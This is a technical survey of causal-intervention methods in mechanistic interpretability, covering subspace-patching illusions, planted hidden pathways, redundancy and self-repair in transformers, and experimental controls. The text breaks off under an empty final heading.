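Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a search for a direction can succeed by combining two directions, even though neither carries the information to the output. One is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

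Their toy network copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$(v_1, v_2, v_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2v_2 + v_3.$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction that gives *v*₁ and *v*₂ equal weight. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have replaced the stored number, but *v*₃ still holds the old one. The patch took the difference between the inputs from *v*₁ and wrote part of it into *v*₂.

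Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. To choose between "John" and "Mary", the model uses a signal about which position in the sentence holds the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) send this signal, and later heads use it to find the other name. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the neurons of that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP). Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

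The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later. The researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in this null space and repeated the patch. For the residual stream, they removed the part that has no effect on the three main heads that use the signal. The table gives the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names and, in brackets, the share of answers that changed. A fall above 100 percent means the model's average preference reversed.

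| Location | Direction found by DAS | Ineffective part removed | Whole component patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) | −8% (0%) |
| Residual stream | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The removal hardly changed the residual-stream direction's effect, but it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Patching all the MLP's neurons even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the search could succeed without anything the MLP had learned.

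In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these results illusions. They argued that a genuine representation can vary partly along null-space directions, because nothing in training forces natural activations to avoid them. They tried to show that the null-space test would reject even *v*₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. The direction of *v*₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing its null-space part left them with (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

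That calculation weakens the patch because it doesn't scale the remainder up to length 1. Makelov and colleagues instead patch along the whole line the remainder lies on. This changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so *v*₃ passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because its remainder lies on the same line. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in the toy network, though it might in GPT-2.

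Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy network artificial, because rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also objected to the GPT-2 evidence. They regard a direction that changes only 4.2 percent of answers as a failed search, and point out that the logit difference can halve without any change in the answer. For example, it falls by about 50 percent if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one component that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading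 directions for factual recall, but there they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which Wu and colleagues rightly call overfitting.

The two groups agree on much of what happens in GPT-2, and neither thinks the MLP normally carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, its accuracy was about 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8, 4 percent among the MLP's neurons, and zero at the MLP's output. A researcher who had only the 46.7 percent figure could conclude that the MLP does normally carry the signal. Patching the whole MLP would take little work and could warn them of the mistake, but it isn't decisive, because two parts of a component could each carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely in so many MLPs.

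### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions relied on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding such pathways themselves. They used four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) and two tasks (subject–verb agreement, and the choice of "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that").

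In each configuration, they planted 24 units in a layer after the intervention. Each unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where *x* is the vector entering that layer's MLP at the last word, *u* is a fixed direction, and the threshold *b* is slightly above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any test prompt. The units therefore stay silent on every test prompt, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention can push *x* past the threshold and activate them.

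The planted units affected the answer through one of four kinds of pathway. "Silent" pathways wrote directly to the output. "Hijack" pathways drove one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drove 64. "In-range" pathways drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual. The state (1, 1) in the equality network is unnatural in the same way, since *h*₁ and *h*₂ can each be 1 but not at the same time.

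Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream in 928 configurations. The interventions included full patches, mean differences of up to five times the normal size, and several versions of DAS. After each one, the researchers switched the planted units off and checked the answer again. If a successful intervention then failed, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen used these known cases to test whether divergence at the site of the intervention is a good warning sign. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance from the nearest natural state scored between 0.20 and 0.62. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 for every model and every kind of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. They suggest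 that a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The method for classifying divergence in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* was inconsistent, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent of values at either end.
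2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer.
3. Run it again, layer by layer, forcing every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the margin in favor of the answer disappears.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin} - \text{margin after clamping})}{\text{typical natural margin}}.$$

The margin is the logit difference in favor of the answer that the intervention produced. It becomes negative if clamping reverses the answer.

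The test works on the equality network when *h*₁ is set to 200. On natural inputs, the neurons *k*₁ to *k*₄ never exceed 1. Clamping cuts *k*₁ from 199 to 1 and *k*₃ from 200 to 1, so the output neuron receives 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −0.98 and the answer returns to "same". When *h*₁ is set to 0 instead, every later neuron is already within its range, so clamping changes nothing.

A second version first moves each layer's activations towards the pattern of the 30 most similar natural runs with the same answer, and then clamps them. This can in principle detect unusual combinations as well as unusual values. The table shows the range of scores across models and tasks:

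| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Matching similar runs, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column partly follow from how a wrong-mechanism success is defined. Clamping a silent pathway switches it off, which is almost the same operation used in that definition. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the informative ones. On the in-range pathways, simple clamping scored at most 0.70 for the three larger models. The second version scored between 0.73 and 0.85 for those models, except for Qwen on the pronoun task, where it was no better than chance.

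Results for single configurations were also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. They therefore base their conclusions on averages over many configurations.

### What an optimizer finds

DAS adjusts its direction until the swaps give the expected answers, regardless of which pathway produces them. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways planted in the network, 81 to 100 percent of its successful swaps depended mainly on the planted units. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but 46 to 76 percent in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen. These figures depend on how strong the researchers made the pathways. They show that DAS will use a convenient shortcut, but they don't measure how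 often trained models contain one.

A stricter version of the test excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of examples, and at least three-quarters of those successes relied mainly on planted units. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20 to 51 percent of successes relied mainly on planted units, probably because some of the genuine signal lay outside the excluded directions. Success after such an exclusion is therefore suspicious but may still be genuine.

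Liu and Chen also tried a penalty in GPT-2 based on unusual activity in the later layers rather than divergence at the site. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied on planted units from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where fewer swaps succeeded but almost all the successful ones still used the planted units.

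### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the indirect object identification task in three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspicious in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search succeeded 2,232 times across the three tasks when barred only from using the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, and none of those successes was suspicious.

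Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns looking suspicious under the same restriction. All of them came from interventions at the last word, where full patches and mean differences produced no suspicious successes. They involved normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because there are no planted units that could be switched off to confirm the diagnosis. Clamping may also exaggerate the dependence if later components react to it.

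The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism and involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or earlier positions.

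These rates also don't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, which concerns a direction among an MLP's neurons. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already found a faithful direction and expected fewer problems. No one has yet used this test to measure how common such shortcuts are among an MLP's neurons.

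## When other parts do the same work or take over

An intervention can miss a cause even if it keeps the network within its natural states. If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may have had no effect, or other components may have done the same work or taken over from it. In **overdetermination**, several causes act together and each would have been enough alone, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment. In **preemption**, one cause acts and a backup would have acted without it, as in the earlier example, where Suzy's rock arrives first.

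### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning causation in a particular case. It asks whether the outcome depends on a variable once we hold other variables at chosen values. In their 2005 version, X = *x* caused an outcome if both actually occurred and we can find other variables W, values *w* for them, and an alternative value *x*′ such that:

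- if we hold W at *w* and set X to *x*′, the outcome does not occur;
- if we hold X at *x*, the outcome still occurs, whether we hold all of W at *w* or only some of it, and even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their original values.

A further condition excludes causes with superfluous parts, which matters only when X stands for several variables.

Suppose two neurons both equal 1 and the output is

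$$y = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2).$$

| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either neuron alone does not change the output. But if we hold *a*₂ at 0, the output is 1 when *a*₁ is 1 and 0 when *a*₁ is 0. Restoring *a*₂ to 1 while *a*₁ is 1 leaves the output at 1, so both conditions hold and *a*₁ is a cause. By the same reasoning, *a*₂ is also a cause.

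The second condition prevents the definition from counting idle backups as causes. Let *S* and *B* equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let *H* with a subscript equal 1 if that person's rock hits the intact bottle:

$$H_S = S, \qquad H_B = B(1 - H_S), \qquad \text{shatters} = \max(H_S, H_B).$$

When both throw, Suzy's rock hits and Billy's does not. If we hold *H*_B at its original value of 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. To make the shattering depend on Billy's throw, we have to stop Suzy's rock. But if we then reset *H*_B to 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. This violates the second condition, so his throw is not a cause.

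Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their original values. Suzy's earlier rock still counts as a cause. With *y* = min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), however, holding *a*₂ at 1 hides the effect of *a*₁, so the cause is the pair of neurons and each is only part of it. The two versions differ on what counts as a cause, but under either one we have to change both neurons to discover that they matter.

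*The Hydra Effect* suggests using this framework to decide whether an output is due to the component that normally acts or to the ones that compensate when it is removed. Under both versions of the definition, a backup that does nothing in the original run is not a cause of that run's output. A researcher can test the component that does act by freezing the backups at their values from the original run and then removing that component.

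### Redundant causes in networks

Mueller argues that simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life but common in neural networks, where thousands of neurons in a layer act at once. His evidence is that researchers can often delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, with little loss in performance.

Redundancy can also arise when a neuron's value levels off gradually, without an exact cap like the one in min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂). Suppose a later neuron has the value σ(6*a*₁ + 6*a*₂ − 3), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. With both inputs at 1, the value is almost exactly 1. Removing one input lowers it by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95. A researcher who removed one input at a time and ignored effects below 0.1 would miss both inputs, so measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't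 solve the problem if the researcher then discards the small ones.

Mueller argues that missing a few components matters, even when there are many to search, because the omissions would not be random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss those kinds.

He also concedes that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote in 2024. There were examples of preemption and evidence that redundancy in general was common. But when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

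Later evidence comes mainly from a small model, GPT-2 small. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched it for circuits using both noising and denoising. They classified a connection as part of an "OR gate" if only denoising found it, an "AND gate" if only noising found it, and an "ADDER gate" if both did. Removing one connection to an OR gate barely changed the model's predictions. This largely follows from the classification, since noising would have found any connection whose removal had a big effect. A more informative result is that, on indirect object identification, the connections to each OR gate came almost entirely from components that earlier work had assigned the same function.

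ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, which supports Mueller's view that overlapping effects usually add. The classification depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, because otherwise some additive connections are put in the wrong group. No one has yet demonstrated exact overdetermination in large models.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found redundant units in a language model with logical operations built into its layers. Ablating a unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends ablating the feature's direction instead, because that removes the feature from all those units at once.

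### Chains of dependence

Redundancy hides causes that act side by side, but a cause at the start of a chain can also be hidden. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the survival does not depend on it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

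Lewis's 1973 theory counts any chain of dependences as causation, so it makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. The boulder is not a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because without it the hiker survives whatever values the other variables take.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. For each possible value of B, some value of A must produce it, and every path from A to C must pass through B. The hiker example fails the second condition because the boulder also affects survival directly, by threatening the hiker. Most components of a network fail it too, since information can travel from one layer to another through many neurons. A transformer's entire residual stream can meet the second condition, but it is too large to be a useful explanation.

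A search that keeps only components with a large effect on the output can therefore leave out the early steps of a computation. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues a list numbered 1, 2, 3 with "4". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for this behavior. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that showed how the model computed that feature.

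Mueller repeated the search, looking for what affected the activation of the layer 3 feature instead of the final prediction, and found layer 0 features for particular numbers. These fed layer 1 features for sequences of numbers in any order, which fed layer 2 features for increasing sequences. A second chain began with features for commas and narrowed to features for commas in lists of numbers.

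The result shows that a circuit for the output can omit steps that explain one of the circuit's parts. It is weaker evidence of non-transitivity, because the omitted features may still have affected the output slightly. The new search also found features for numbers inside citations, probably because the test texts contained many citations. Mueller recommends including some of these local causes, testing on more varied text to filter out incidental ones, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

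### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first noticed compensation in language models while studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The three main heads that copy the correct name have eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name's logit normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57, and that ablating the three main heads changes this difference by only 0.28. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

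*The Hydra Effect* extended the finding to a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers.

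Two responses accounted for the difference. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For ablations of layer 23 of 32, they explained 92 percent of the variance in how much later layers changed, and nearly all of that change came from the MLPs.

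This model learned to compensate even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause, cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text, rather than whole layers on selected prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

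"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair after ablating individual attention heads in several families of models, mainly in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. The paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

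Part of the effect needs no other component to respond. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor *S* that is proportional to the vector's length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

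Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so the 2 percent rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough figure because the ratio is unstable.

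Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to a small number of MLP neurons. Suppose an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. Different neurons compensated on different prompts.

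More speculatively, they suggest that successive layers refine a guess about the next token, and that a later head does a task only if no earlier head has done it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do copy names in some other texts, and also when researchers give them the input that the main heads normally receive. However, the heads that perform basic tasks such as induction do not seem to have replacements, so this account cannot describe every part of a model.

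### Opposition and takeover

Anti-erasure and a backup that switches on can look the same under ablation. In both networks in the table below, an early component sends a signal *x* to the output. In one, a later component always subtracts 0.7*x*. In the other, a backup contributes 0.7 when *x* falls below 0.25 and nothing otherwise.

| Signal *x* | Opposing component | Output with opposition | Backup component | Output with backup |
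|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing the signal lowers the output by 0.3 in both networks and raises the later component's contribution by 0.7. Halving the signal distinguishes the networks, because it changes the later component's contribution if that component opposes the signal, but not if it is a backup.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this idea to argue that apparent self-repair is usually the release of opposition that was already there. The researchers gave four language models true and false statements that differed in one detail and measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer, "True" or "False". The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

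In each model, replacing the activations of a "core" of one or two neurons with those from the opposite statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value on one scale. Let *a* be a core neuron's value on the current prompt, *a*′ its value on the opposite prompt, and *m* the midpoint between them. A replacement value *v* has the dose

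$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite prompt. The earlier number neuron, which equals 7 after a plural subject and 5 after a singular one, shows how different the usual ablations are on this scale:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Dose, plural subject | Dose, singular subject |
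|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own value | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | 7 or 5 | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 |
| Optimal | 5.73 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Setting the neuron to zero reverses its signal on plural sentences and makes it six times as strong on singular ones. Real neurons are less regular. In the four models, mean ablation had a dose near 0 on average, but the dose could reach 5.1 in either direction when a neuron's values on the two prompts were close together. Standard ablations therefore give different prompts different doses, usually without the researcher knowing it.

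To measure a later component *r*, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose on both prompts of a pair. They then replaced *r*'s value on one prompt with its value on the other and recorded how much the preference for the right answer fell. This fall is *r*'s contribution *E*, which is positive if *r* supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. They propose that, for doses between −1 and 1,

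$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The first term is what *r* contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is the same for both and measures how *r*'s contribution changes with the core's signal. As that signal weakens, a component with a negative slope, called a "counterweight", contributes more to the right answer, while one with a positive slope, called a "relay", contributes less.

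For a counterweight neuron in Qwen's layer 27, the line fitted to its contribution on true statements is −1.78 − 1.16λ. Its measured contribution was −2.86 in the original run and −0.50 when the core had its value from the opposite statement. The neuron therefore pushed against the right answer in both runs, but less strongly after the intervention. A researcher doing an ablation study would measure this change as a gain of 2.36 and might call it repair.

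Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which components to test, looking for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The core could affect 81 of these components. Of those, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive), seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

They fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new interventions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these results with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. The share of variance the lines explained ranged from 65 percent in Mistral to 91 percent in Llama.

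Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative, and it correlated with a component's contribution in the original run about as strongly as with the slope's steepness.

They repeated the test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the components. The core consisted of two of the three main copying heads, and ten other heads came late enough for the core to affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes: five backup heads, the third copying head, and L10H7, the copy-suppression head, whose slope was seven times as steep as the next steepest. An eighth head had a curved response that became almost straight when they fixed L10H7 along with the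 core.

### Limits of the dose law

Of the 81 slopes, 68 differed from zero, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is a straight line. Most responses were close to straight. However, the new doses lay between the old ones, so predicting their results shows mainly that the response is smooth. Joining the neighboring measurements predicted the new results better than the fitted lines did, and a quadratic curve did better still. For doses beyond −1, the response leveled off and the law no longer held.

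The lines also describe averages over hundreds of prompts. If a backup switched on at a different dose for each prompt, its average contribution could still rise smoothly. Ruling this out would require seeing gradual responses on single prompts.

A negative slope also does not always mean opposition. "Release of opposition" describes the Qwen neuron well, but not every counterweight. The fitted line for one direction in Mistral is 0.302 − 0.083λ, which is positive at every dose from −1 to 1. This direction supports the right answer throughout and supports it more when the core's signal weakens, as a gradual backup would.

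Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law does not cover components that are inactive in the original run and switch on only after an ablation, and that their results do not rule out such components. They studied true-or-false answers at a single position, plus one task in GPT-2. In the larger models, they chose components for their connection to words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold elsewhere.

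Much of the earlier work fits the new account. A neuron that performs anti-erasure by subtracting 0.7*x* is a counterweight in the strict sense, and *The Hydra Effect* already described the responses it measured as approximately linear. Uncontrolled doses could also explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed, but nobody has tested the law on ordinary training text.

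The LayerNorm result from Ahmad and colleagues is unaffected. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the three components they checked. However, their intervention replaces a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as a deletion usually does.

The backup heads are the hardest to explain by released opposition alone. Gong and colleagues found that, for most of these heads, ablation has a larger effect once the main heads are gone. If a head had only stopped opposing the correct name, ablating it would have a smaller effect. Together with the negative slopes, this suggests that the backups contribute more when the main heads are removed, at least partly in proportion to how much of the main heads' signal is missing.

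### Testing combinations

The simplest way to handle redundancy is joint ablation, which removes several components in the same run. Comparing its effect with the sum of the effects of removing each component alone also indicates how the components interact. In each row below, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both 1 and the original output is 1.

| Output | Loss without *a*₁ | Loss without *a*₂ | Loss without both | Joint loss minus sum |
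|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2: effects add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| *a*₁ × *a*₂: both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Testing every combination is impossible, because the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, including 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A common shortcut is a greedy search, which tests components one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unnecessary. With min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), it would remove whichever neuron it tested first and keep the other, so the resulting circuit would depend on the order of the search.

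When the main components are already known, ablation in sequence is much cheaper. The researcher removes them and then tests every other component again. Gong and colleagues score each candidate by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score} = \text{effect with the main components removed} - \text{effect with them present}.$$

In the version of the rock example where Suzy's rock arrives first, removing Billy's throw has no effect if Suzy throws but prevents the shattering if she doesn't. Billy therefore scores 1, while an irrelevant bystander scores 0. Single ablations in the original run, where Suzy throws, could not distinguish Billy from the bystander.

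For GPT-2 small, the method needs two ablation runs for each of 141 candidate heads, plus two shared runs for comparison. It ranked a documented backup head above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Its top-ranked heads still included some that were not backups. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the outputs of the heads it had identified at their original values, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, which shows that these heads accounted for much of the compensation.

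Sequential ablation does not help when two causes act together and removing either one alone has no noticeable effect, because the researcher doesn't know which component to remove first. Mueller therefore recommends injecting activations as well as removing them. In a run where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both 0, setting either to 1 raises min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂) from 0 to 1, which reveals that component's effect. The injected value should be one that the component takes on some real input, to avoid activating hidden pathways. Like denoising, injection misses components that have an effect only in combination, and it shows what a component can do but not what it did in the original run.

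Chen and colleagues combined noising with denoising, which finds both kinds of component but takes roughly twice as much computation as one search. The combination also made the results more consistent. When they searched for 1,000-connection circuits for indirect object identification, repeated searches differed by 5 to 90 more connections on average with noising alone than with both, depending on the search method.

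A researcher can also remove an entire circuit and search again for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The new searches found almost nothing that could do the task, which is good evidence that the models had no compact backup the method could detect. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it were spread over many more connections or appeared only on different data.

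## Comparing the effect with controls and rival explanations

Suppose a researcher changes the value along one direction at "keys", and the logit difference between "are" and "is" falls by 3. The change may have removed the plural signal. But a bug in the code, any large disturbance at that word, or general damage to the model's grammar could also lower the logit difference. Controls test these alternatives by repeating the experiment with one part changed.

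### What each control rules out

| Control | How to run it | What a clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No-op | Run the whole procedure, but write back the direction's own value | A bug, or a test that the model passes without any intervention |
| Random direction of equal size | Move the vector just as far in a random direction | Sensitivity to any disturbance of that size |
| Wrong target | Change the number of "cabinet" instead of "keys", or make the change at another word | An effect that does not depend on which noun's number changes, or where |
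| Unrelated task | Make the intended change, then test the model on tense or on facts | General damage to the model |

The intended change should have little effect on the unrelated task, which is a test of what Canby and colleagues call selectivity. The other three controls should have little effect on agreement.

A random direction is a weak control. In a vector of 768 neurons, a random step typically moves the vector along any given direction by only 1/√768, or 3.6 percent, of the step's length. If the model depends on only a few directions at that word, nearly every random step will barely move the vector along them. A direction that encodes tense would be a stronger control, because the model responds to it.

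Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used most of these controls on a network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They changed its hidden state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to make the network continue as if one disc had a different velocity. The network then predicted the next 12 steps unaided. They counted an edit as successful only if the errors stayed within limits set in advance, including a limit on changes to the positions and velocities the edit should have left alone. Random changes of equal size did not pass in any of three newly trained models, and the wrong-disc and wrong-time controls also gave the expected results.

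Edits to a disc's position had a different result. The intended edit passed the basic test in all three models tested, which would have looked like a success without controls, but a random change and no change at all also passed. None of the models passed the comparison with edits to the wrong disc. One likely reason that even no change passed is that the basic test was too lenient. The shift in position was at most 0.36 on the study's normalized scale, while the velocity test allowed an error of 0.39 in the edited value. If the limit for positions was similar, a model that ignored the edit would still have passed.

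### Effect sizes and thresholds

Liu and Chen counted a model as passing if at least 80 percent of its velocity edits succeeded in cases without collisions and at least 80 percent succeeded in cases with them. One new model passed with 87 and 91 percent, while another failed with 71 and 97 percent. The pass/fail results don't show that the failing model did better on collisions.

Suppose a researcher counts a component as a cause only if removing it lowers the logit difference by at least 0.5. An attention head that lowers it by 0.6 when removed would count as a cause. If removing any one of ten other heads lowers it by 0.4, all ten would count as non-causes, even if removing them together lowered it from 4 to 0. When a component's true effect is exactly 0.5, its measured effect will fall below the threshold about half the time, so two careful studies could disagree about it because of sampling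 alone.

A threshold is still useful for decisions such as whether to keep a component in a circuit. Researchers should set it before the experiment and take the controls into account. If random directions often lower the logit difference by 0.4, a fall of 0.5 is weak evidence. Reporting the size of the effect, its uncertainty and the effect of each control lets readers apply a different threshold.

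### Searching until something works

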